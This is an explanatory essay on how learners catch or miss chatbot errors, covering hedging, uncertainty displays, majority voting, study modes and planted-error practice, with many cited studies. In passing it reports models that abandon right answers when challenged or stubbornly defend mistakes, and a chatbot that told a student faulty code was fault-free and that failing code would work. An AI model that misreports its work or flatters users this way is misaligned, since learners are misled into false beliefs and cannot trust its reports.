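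The participants' accounts may not match their behaviour. Some said both that they always checked the model's output and that they accepted its summaries uncritically. The survey's example of a hallucination also changed some answers. One participant wrote that seeing it made them feel insecure about every answer AI had ever given them.

### The selection argument

If people lose trust only when they discover errors, their trust depends on a biased sample of the errors they receive, because they discover more of them in subjects they know. Their distrust should therefore grow mainly in those subjects, where they can already catch many of the errors. In a new subject, they miss most errors and have little reason to become suspicious.

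Suppose someone knows history well but is new to statistics, and gets 100 answers in each subject from the same model. Ten in each subject are wrong. The table uses the expert's rates from the earlier worked example for history and the novice's rates for statistics.

| | History | Statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers received | 10 | 10 |
| Errors caught | 8 | 1.5 |
| Errors accepted | 2 | 8.5 |
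| Right answers rejected | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Answers the person thinks are wrong | 12.5 | 6 |

The model seems about twice as reliable in statistics as in history, although the person accepts more than four times as many errors there.

The last row also shows a gap in the argument, because an imagined error lowers trust as much as a real one. Three quarters of the statistics answers that this person rejects are right. Deutsch and Oca's engineering students also rejected many correct answers, and Blanchard and colleagues note that people can reject an answer without finding an error in it. A beginner can therefore have bad reasons for distrusting a model, too.

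People can also learn about errors without finding them. Some of Ryser's participants lost trust after seeing one example of an error in a survey, and a news report or a teacher could have the same effect. The participant who distrusted ChatGPT most in unfamiliar areas did the opposite of what the argument predicts. One person's description of their own habits does not refute the argument, but it shows that people can decide to be careful because they know little.

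Distrust can lead learners to find errors, as well as result from finding them. In the statistics experiment by Li and colleagues, learners who had less trust in the chatbot correctly reported more of its errors. A suspicious learner may check more, find more errors and become more suspicious, while a trusting learner checks little and finds no reason to trust the chatbot less. Small initial differences in trust could then grow, even between learners using the same model. This is only a tendency, and it assumes that nobody else points out the errors.

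### Carrying distrust into a new subject

Learners usually know some subjects well. The historian in the example could notice that the model often gets history wrong and become more careful with its answers about statistics. If they combined their experience of both subjects, they would put the error rate at about 9%, close to the true 10%.

Some evidence suggests that people do generalise in this way. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expected an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence that they were not. That habit weakens the selection argument, but it can also mislead learners. If the model were wrong on only 2% of statistics answers, a learner who combined the two subjects would still estimate an error rate of about 9% and be too suspicious of the statistics answers.

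People may also generalise from errors that reveal little about a model's overall ability. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, found that people treat failures on tasks that humans find easy as strong evidence about an AI's overall performance. In a field experiment with an AI that gave parenting advice, potential users lost trust when its answers were less like the ones they expected, even though these answers were no more informative about its quality. A learner who sees a model miscount the letters in a word might conclude that it cannot explain a derivative. But Anthis and colleagues found no significant difference in bids between people who saw failures on easy diagrams and people who saw failures on hard ones, so the effect may depend on the task.

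Some people may not generalise from an error at all. The novelist Michael Crichton (2002) described reading a newspaper article on a subject one knows, finding it full of mistakes, then turning the page and believing the report on foreign affairs. He called this Gell-Mann amnesia, after a conversation with the physicist Murray Gell-Mann. He contrasted it with ordinary life, where people soon discount everything said by someone who consistently lies to them.

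Crichton's account is an anecdote from a speech he said he would give without factual support. He claimed that amnesia was the only possible explanation, but readers may reasonably think that a newspaper has better reporters on foreign affairs than on physics. Chatbot users can reason similarly, since a model's accuracy varies between subjects. This reasoning is weaker when the error could occur in any subject, as an invented reference could. A historian who has caught a chatbot inventing several references has good reason to look up the references in its statistics answers too.

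### The costs of too much distrust

A learner who rejects correct answers loses the knowledge in them and may keep a false belief that the model would have corrected. Suppose that a student is right on 60 of 100 exercises alone and a model is right on 90. If the student distrusts the model so much that they always keep their own answer, they give up 30 right answers in order to avoid 10 wrong ones from the model. (They may learn more by struggling alone, but only if somebody eventually shows them which answers were wrong.)

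General suspicion can also lead people to doubt accurate material. Lin and Zhang showed 433 people science posts with and without an "AI-generated" label, and the label made correct posts seem less credible. The study tested social media posts, not tutoring, but a learner who doubts everything from a chatbot could similarly reject true answers.

A learner who stops using a model after a bad answer may go on distrusting it after the reason has gone, because they never see the good answers that would have restored their trust or find out that a newer version makes fewer mistakes. Somebody who goes back to a good textbook may lose little. The loss is greater for a person with nobody else to ask, such as the student in India who told Anthropic that their professor teaches 60 people and won't take many questions. Without the model, such a person might give up the subject.

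There is little direct evidence of how often learners give up a subject after finding an error. Two of Ryser's participants said they had cut back on using language models as a supporting tool, and another had gone back to searching with Google, but none of these changes amounts to giving up a subject.

### When a model apologises

When a learner objects to an answer, the model may apologise and give a different one. The model generates this apology in response to the objection. It does not show that anything checked the first answer, though a learner could mistake it for the discovery of an error. Some models change their answers too easily when challenged, while others defend mistakes. One Brazilian employee told Anthropic that they had to take photos to convince an AI that it was wrong.

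What the learner can infer depends on how often the model abandons right answers as well as wrong ones. Let w be the chance that the first answer was wrong, b the chance that the model changes a wrong answer after an objection, and a the chance that it changes a right one. If the model changes its answer, the chance that the first answer was wrong is

wb / [wb + (1 − w)a]

The table gives illustrative results for a model whose first answers are wrong 10% of the time.

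| Wrong answers changed (b) | Right answers changed (a) | Chance the first answer was wrong, if the model changes it | Chance the first answer was wrong, if the model keeps it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 10% | 10% |
| 60% | 30% | 18% | 6% |
| 60% | 5% | 57% | 4% |

In the first row, an apology gives no evidence about whether the original answer was right. In the second, the model is twice as likely to change a wrong answer as a right one, but the original answer is still probably right after an apology, because far more of the model's original answers were right than wrong. A learner who takes every apology as an admission of error will replace right answers with wrong ones and trust the model too little.

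When learners give a reason for their objection instead of just asking "Are you sure?", they have a way to check the model's next answer. For example, if they point out that a standard deviation of 7 is impossible when no value is more than 4 from the mean, they can see whether the new calculation fixes this. An apology from the model doesn't explain why it was wrong. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, students who had seen the unhelpful model fail repeatedly thought it about as likely that the model was making honest errors (5.7 out of 7) as that somebody had instructed it to mislead them (5.9). They knew the model was unreliable, but not whether to expect occasional mistakes or consistently false advice.

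## Which warnings, designs and study habits help a learner

A model's apology comes only after someone objects to its answer. A warning shown with the answer could prompt a learner to object, but it helps only if it appears more often with wrong answers than with right ones. The same is true of anything else a learner might treat as a warning sign, such as a broken link or a calculation that doesn't match the answer key.

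### What makes a warning informative

Suppose 10 of a model's 100 answers are wrong. If the model hedges on all 100, a hedged answer has a 10% chance of being wrong, which is no more than the learner knew already. Now suppose it hedges on 60% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones.

| | Wrong answers | Right answers | Chance that the answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 6 | 9 | 40% |
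| Not hedged | 4 | 81 | About 5% |

The hedge multiplies the odds of an error by 60/10, or 6, from 1:9 to 6:9. Its d′ is about 1.5, much better than the novice's 0.6 in the earlier worked example but below the expert's 2.5.

Most hedged answers are still right, so the learner should check them rather than reject them. For the novice in the earlier example, a 5-minute check of a hedged answer saves 0.4 × 0.4 × 60 = 9.6 minutes on average. Checking an unhedged answer saves only about 1.1 minutes, so it isn't worth the time. A novice who checks only the hedged answers will find two or three of the six errors in them and miss the four errors in unhedged answers.

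### Warnings that appear with every answer

The notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info" is the same for every answer, so it cannot show which ones to check. *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) reports a randomised trial of whether the notice makes people more careful in general. In the trial, 186 fourth-year medical students each read three invented cases and chose between two diagnoses for each. Feedback attributed to ChatGPT then argued for the other diagnosis, and the student could switch. Students who saw the notice changed 15.9% of their diagnoses, compared with 15.3% for those who did not.

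The title is stronger than the trial's evidence supports. Every case included signs of both conditions, so the feedback was not clearly wrong, and the trial measured how readily students took advice rather than whether they caught errors. The students were also wary to begin with, giving the advice about half the weight that people gave advice in similar earlier studies, so the notice had little room to make them warier. A beginner who trusts a chatbot completely might react differently. The estimate is also imprecise, as the data are compatible with the notice either halving or doubling the odds of a switch.

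In their review, Blanchard and colleagues found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures they examined. Descriptions of where a particular system tends to fail worked better, helping people detect errors and rely on the system appropriately in three kinds of task. For example, a learner who read that a model often gets the findings of obscure papers wrong would know which answers to check. But somebody has to find out where each model fails and update the description when the model changes.

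General training in AI seems to leave people vulnerable to errors too. NEJM Clinician summarises a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT, which about 70% of them did. Those given a version with planted errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those given a version without them. The course did not make the physicians immune to the errors, but the trial cannot show whether it helped, because everyone had taken it.

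Designers can also build the warning into the chatbot's wording. In their 2026 follow-up experiment, Li and colleagues gave learners in a science and maths setting a chatbot that expressed uncertainty in every answer. The learners adopted fewer of its wrong answers, but the effects on learning were mixed. By the arithmetic above, learners can't use constant hedging to tell which answers are wrong, so they may have doubted the right ones as well and lost the benefit of them. This is an inference, but it fits Li and colleagues' recommendation that designers make the signal more credible and keep learners engaged when they turn away from the chatbot.

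Yazan and colleagues found a similar trade-off in an experiment with factual questions. People who trusted chatbots more were less accurate when the chatbot was wrong, but not when it was right. Lowering everyone's trust would therefore prevent some mistakes and cause others.

Li and colleagues also tested a chatbot that wrote shorter answers. Learners became better at detecting errors involving a logical fallacy, though they did not consult other resources more. A fallacy lies within the answer, so it should be easier to see when there is less text around it, but a false date looks the same whatever the answer's length. Shorter answers may also leave out explanation that a beginner needs.

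### Hedging only when the model is unsure

A warning can vary from answer to answer if the model has some information about its own reliability. Steyvers and colleagues found that people judged answers more accurately when the wording matched the model's measured confidence. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced people's reliance on wrong answers more than an impersonal phrase did.

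Their own experiment tested three ways of displaying uncertainty to 192 US adults who had degrees but didn't work in medicine. Each participant answered eight hard medical questions using responses from GPT-4o mini, half of which were wrong. One group saw a bar showing the model's uncertainty about the whole response. Another saw a diagram with a separate uncertainty figure for each step of the reasoning, and a third saw the uncertain words shaded in red. A fourth group saw no uncertainty display. Everyone could open links in the response or search the web.

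| Uncertainty displayed for | Agreed with right responses | Agreed with wrong responses | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 83% | 52% | 66% |
| The whole response | 77% | 55% | 62% |
| Each reasoning step | 82% | 52% | 65% |
| Each word | 89% | 57% | 65% |

None of the displays raised accuracy. Shading the words made people agree with the model more, by about as much when it was wrong as when it was right. People who saw the diagram opened links on an estimated 32% of questions, compared with 56% in the group with no display, and they also searched the web less. They seem to have treated the figures as a substitute for checking.

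Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the displays failed partly because models are often overconfident in wrong responses. If so, the figures did not separate wrong responses from right ones well enough to be useful. The questions were also very hard for laypeople, so those who were warned could look for an answer and fail to find or understand it. A learner with a suitable textbook might do better, but the experiment did not test learners.

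The hedges models produce by default are not reliable either. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) analysed how five commercial models expressed uncertainty and found that it varied greatly with the subject and the conversation. The gap between expressed confidence and accuracy reached 44%. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) reports that models use phrases like "very likely" differently from people, and that people's own readings vary between fields and cultures. A student may therefore take "probably" to mean much more or much less than the model's accuracy justifies.

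Learners can check whether a model's hedged answers are wrong more often than its unhedged ones by giving it exercises that have an answer key. If the two error rates are about the same, learners can ignore the hedges. This takes a few dozen exercises, since a model that is right 90% of the time makes few errors to count. The result may not carry over to another subject. Choosing a model that often abstains when it lacks the answer is less work but leaves more questions unanswered.

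### Links to sources

People relied less on wrong answers that cited sources. Blanchard and colleagues explain this by saying that a link makes an answer easier to check, though it doesn't mark the answer as doubtful. People also relied less on wrong answers with visible inconsistencies. Explanations alone were not associated with less reliance, perhaps because they make an answer feel complete without making it easier to evaluate. The main experiment the review cites on this tested people answering factual questions, not students on a course.

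Links help only those who open them, which few people did in the ChatGPT and Google studies described earlier. Participants in the experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues used links more, but even the group with no uncertainty display, which opened links on over half of the questions, agreed with about half of the wrong responses. Some participants became suspicious of the model when they noticed that a link was broken or led to an irrelevant page. Such links can be a useful warning if they accompany wrong answers more often than right ones. A working link to a relevant page is weaker evidence that the answer is right, because the page may not support the claim. Learners need time to find and understand the supporting passage, so a link to a paragraph is more useful than a link to a book.

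### Taking the most common of several answers

Developers can also remove some errors before a learner sees them. Zachary Pardos and Shreya Bhandari asked ChatGPT to solve each of a set of maths problems ten times, grouped similar solutions and kept the most common answer. KQED's *Researchers Combat AI Hallucinations in Math* gives the error rates:

| Subject | One answer | Most common of ten |
|---|---|---|
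| Basic high-school algebra | 25% | 0% |
| Intermediate algebra | 47% | 2% |
| College algebra | 27% | 2% |
| Statistics | 29% | 13% |

The study appeared in May 2024, and current models make far fewer mistakes in school algebra on a single attempt. But the contrast between algebra and statistics still shows that how well the method works depends on how a model's errors are distributed.

Taking the majority answer from repeated attempts favors the answer the model gives most often, whether or not it is right. If a question has two possible answers and the model gives the right one 70% of the time, the majority of 11 independent attempts will be right about 92% of the time. But if the model gives the right answer only 30% of the time, the majority will be right about 8% of the time.

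A set of questions usually contains both kinds. If 80 are of the first kind and 20 of the second, single attempts would produce 62 right answers on average and voting about 75. But on the 20 harder questions, voting would raise the average number of errors from 14 to about 18. More attempts don't correct a mistake that the model makes every time, as GPT-5.1 did on two mechanics questions.

Disagreement among the attempts is more useful to a learner. If ten attempts produce four different answers to a question with one right answer, at least three of those answers are wrong, and the learner needs to check a textbook. Ten attempts take roughly ten times the computation of one, or leave the learner with ten answers to read if they compare them by hand. Pardos and Bhandari removed the remaining wrong solutions before testing the hints on learners, so their study can't show how the 13% error rate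 that remained in statistics would have affected students.

### Whether help in spotting falsehoods builds the skill

A tool that points out errors might also teach people to find errors on their own. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025) tested this at the MIT Media Lab with real and fake news stories, in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*. In each of three sessions over four weeks, 67 adults judged whether four headlines with pictures were real. They then discussed each item with a chatbot that could search the web, judged it again, and judged some new items alone. The researchers had already removed the items that the chatbot misclassified, so its help was unusually accurate.

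Talking to the chatbot raised accuracy by 21 percentage points on average. When people judged new items without it, their accuracy was about 15 points lower in the last session than in the first. Nearly all of the decline came from fake news items.

The experiment had no control group that judged news for a month without a chatbot, so boredom or harder items in the later sessions could explain part of the decline. More than a third of the 105 people recruited were also missing from the final sample. The results are good evidence that people did not gain the skill, but weaker evidence that the chatbot made them worse at it. They also concern news pictures, and a student looking for a false definition needs different knowledge.

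Rani and colleagues then looked at what the chatbot had done in each conversation. When it asked more guiding questions, people tended to be slightly less accurate on fake items during the conversation (a correlation of −0.18) but more accurate afterwards (0.29). MIT Media Lab's *Does using AI help us learn or just get quick answers?* concludes that systems that structure a user's reasoning may be better for learning than systems that give answers. The evidence for this is only correlational, because the researchers did not assign people to receive more questions. One prompt to reflect, asking people how confident they were, was associated with markedly lower accuracy afterwards (−0.42).

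### Study modes and tutors that withhold answers

Several companies now sell chatbots with a mode that works through guiding questions. For ChatGPT's study mode, OpenAI worked with teachers and other specialists to write instructions for the model to break a topic into steps, check the student's understanding and offer guided practice. OpenAI said in *Introducing study mode* that it planned to train this behaviour into its main models once it had learned what worked.

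OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) reports early results from a randomised study of more than 300 college students preparing for exams. The control group used ordinary online resources such as Google Search and YouTube, with AI summaries switched off. In microeconomics, students with access to study mode scored about 15% higher than the control group. In neuroscience, their scores were not distinguishable from the control group's, and technical problems had reduced their study time. Since nobody in the study used ordinary ChatGPT, the results can't show whether study mode's special instructions caused the higher microeconomics scores.

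Trials that compare two versions of the same tool provide better evidence about the design. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) summarises several such trials, along with a trial of Guided Learning, the equivalent mode in Google's Gemini. The effects are in standard deviations of the test scores, so a gain of 0.2 would move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 58th.

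| Design | Learners | Compared with | Effect on a test without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with instructions to withhold answers | Turkish high-school students, maths | Ordinary GPT-4 | +0.18 |
| A tutor that gives step-by-step support | Programming students in Munich | Ordinary ChatGPT | No clear difference |
| A structured sequence of prompts | Undergraduates, construction engineering | The same assistant without the prompts | +0.78 |
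| Written advice on using ChatGPT to learn | Students in Nottingham, Esperanto | Ordinary ChatGPT | No gain |
| Gemini's Guided Learning | 1,423 pupils in Sierra Leone, maths | Usual lessons | +0.26 |

In the Turkish trial, students with ordinary GPT-4 scored 0.19 standard deviations below those without AI. Students with the withholding version scored about the same as those without AI, so its instructions prevented a loss but did not produce a gain. Evidence on the learning mode in Anthropic's Claude is harder to find.

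These trials measured how much students learned, not how many false statements they noticed. A tutor that asks questions gives the learner fewer statements to believe, which should reduce the harm from hallucinations. But the same model must also judge the learner's replies, and it may approve a wrong one. The programming students whose grader marked wrong answers right learned less as a result, so this risk is worth testing separately.

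*EduWild* (2026) analysed 900 conversations between adult learners and chatbots set up by teachers, and found that the chatbots failed to follow the teacher's planned steps and limits more often than they gave incorrect content. In a test with 200 people playing students, extra software to control the chatbots reduced the failures it targeted by 65% per conversation. The largest reductions were in giving learners too much material and asking several questions at once.

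Instructors can fit a tutor to their own course. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) describes tools such as a practice tutor that withholds final answers and a programming helper that explains errors without writing the graded code. Other tools draw their explanations from the course material, so students can compare the two. The trial found that such tools improved learning overall, but this result does not show that withholding answers was the reason. Teachers need time to set up all these designs, and students need more time to use them, since working through a guiding question takes longer than reading an answer.

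### Learning the basics before using a chatbot

If knowledge helps students spot errors, they should be safer using chatbots once they know something about the subject. In Stevens News, Tiffany Li suggests that instructors might keep chatbots away from students who are first learning a concept and introduce them later, when students know the basics and are preparing for a test. Li offers this as interim advice and has not tested it.

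Two experiments suggest that beginners learn less if they wait to use AI. In one, Contractor and Reyes gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study a subject most of them knew little about, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Only some could use ChatGPT or other AI tools. Those with access scored 7.2 percentage points higher on a test straight afterwards and 3.9 points higher a week later, without AI on either test. Any false statements they met did not cancel the benefit. They also had an introductory text and the web, so they were not relying on the chatbot alone.

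The other experiment, which Contractor and Reyes summarise, varied the order of study directly. Fischer and colleagues had 334 university students in Berlin learn from two extracts of a microeconomics textbook. Some could use a tutor based on GPT-4 throughout, while others could use it only after ten minutes of reading alone. Compared with students who had only the textbook, those with the tutor throughout gained 0.34 standard deviations. Those who read alone first gained 0.13, which could be due to chance.

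This result does not refute Li's suggestion. The tutor drew on the textbook extracts, so it probably made few errors that prior knowledge would have helped learners catch, and ten minutes of reading covers much less than the basics of a course. The result does show that a delay can deprive beginners of useful help. A fair test would use a chatbot that makes mistakes at a realistic rate, introduce it at different points in a course, and measure both learning and error detection.

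### Attempting a problem first

A learner who works out an answer before asking can compare it with the model's. Suppose a student is right on 60 of 100 exercises and the model on 90, their errors are independent, and they never give the same wrong answer. The student then disagrees with all 10 of the model's wrong answers and with 36 of its 90 right ones. The model is wrong in 10 of these 46 disagreements, or about 22%, compared with 10% of all the exercises, and it is never wrong when the two agree.

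Under these assumptions, disagreement is an informative warning, though a much weaker one than the selective hedge. A student who checked a textbook after every disagreement would do so 46 times to find 10 errors. There is no warning when the model's answer reflects a misconception the student also holds, as seems to have happened with o1's solution in the Georgia Tech course. The warning also helps only if the student checks. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people answered first and still usually gave up a right answer when a model argued against it.

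The evidence for attempting a problem first is more about learning than about detecting errors. Kumar and colleagues found that explanations helped most when people had already tried the problem. Contractor and Reyes cite a comparison in which people who asked an AI for hints later scored 0.29 standard deviations higher when working without the AI than people who asked for answers. People chose which kind of help to ask for, so the difference may partly reflect existing differences between the groups.

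Even a model that never errs can do harm when it supplies answers too easily. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 354 people worked on fraction problems. Some of them could use GPT-5 on the first 12 problems, and the researchers had given it the solutions, so typing "answer?" was enough to get the right one. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning. On the last three problems, these people did worse and persisted less than those who had worked alone throughout. A more accurate model would not have helped them, but a rule of trying each problem before asking might have. Such a rule takes time and causes frustration, especially for those who find the subject hardest.

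### Answer keys and claims that can be tested

An answer key settles many disagreements between a learner and a model. It shows learners whether the model's result was right, and people need that feedback to match their reliance on a model to its accuracy. A mismatch is an excellent warning because, unless the key has a misprint, the model's result differs from the key exactly when the result is wrong. The key doesn't expose a false explanation that comes with a correct result, and it can tempt a learner to copy. In the fraction experiment, people saw the correct solution whenever they submitted a wrong answer, but this did not prevent the harm from having an assistant that gave answers on request.

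Where there is no answer key, a learner can ask the chatbot for a claim that a calculation or a small experiment can test. For example, a chatbot might wrongly say that the standard deviation measures how uncertain the mean is. If that were true, the standard deviation should shrink as the sample grows, since more data make the mean more certain. The learner can ask the chatbot what should happen and then try it in a spreadsheet, drawing random values from a population with a standard deviation of 10. This test requires no knowledge of sampling distributions. The standard deviation stays near 10 for both 25 and 2,500 values, which shows that the definition is false. The standard error, which does measure the uncertainty of the mean, falls from about 2 to 0.2.

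Nobody seems to have tested this habit on learners who face hallucinated definitions, so its value there is an inference. Thinking of a good test can also be hard for a beginner, and the false claim may pass a test that the chatbot proposes. Many facts can't be tested this way and must be checked against a source.

Programming offers some evidence, since students can test the AI's code by running it. *Coordination Regimes in Student–GenAI Interaction* found that high achievers tended to delegate a task to the AI and then verify the result, while low achievers delegated and then retreated. The groups differed most in how often students ran the code and told the AI what happened. Stronger students may find this easier, so the pattern doesn't prove that the habit made them better.

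Learners also have to trust a test result over what the chatbot says about it. *How Do Programming Students Use Generative AI?* (2025) used a task designed to lead GPT-3.5, now a very old model, to produce wrong code. After one student's attempts kept failing the automatic tests, the chatbot said that the faulty code in the exercise had no faults, so there was nothing to solve. The student decided that the study was a trick and left. Another chatbot reply assured a student that a solution would work when the tests had already shown that it didn't. Learners are perhaps less likely to be talked out of rejecting an answer if they decide beforehand what test result would make them reject it.

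### Practising on planted mistakes

A course can also give students practice in finding errors, as the Georgia Tech exam did. *Beyond the Perfect Assistant* (2026) describes AlgoGPT, a programming tutor with two modes. In one, the student writes the code and the tutor responds with guiding questions. In the other, the student gives instructions in plain language and the tutor deliberately writes code with subtle mistakes or missing steps for the student to find.

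Research on erroneous worked examples supports planting errors for students to find, but it also suggests that beginners may need someone to point out where the mistake is. A tutor that planted the error can do this because it has a record of what it changed. A student who misses the error and never sees the correction would come away with a false belief taught by the course.

Whether such practice carries over to ordinary study is unknown. A student who expects a mistake in every exercise, like the engineering students who judged solutions that were wrong half the time, meets errors much more often than a good model makes them. Bursts of frequent targets helped people in visual search, which gives some reason for hope, but they also raised the number of false alarms. A course that tries this should therefore count how many correct answers its students reject.
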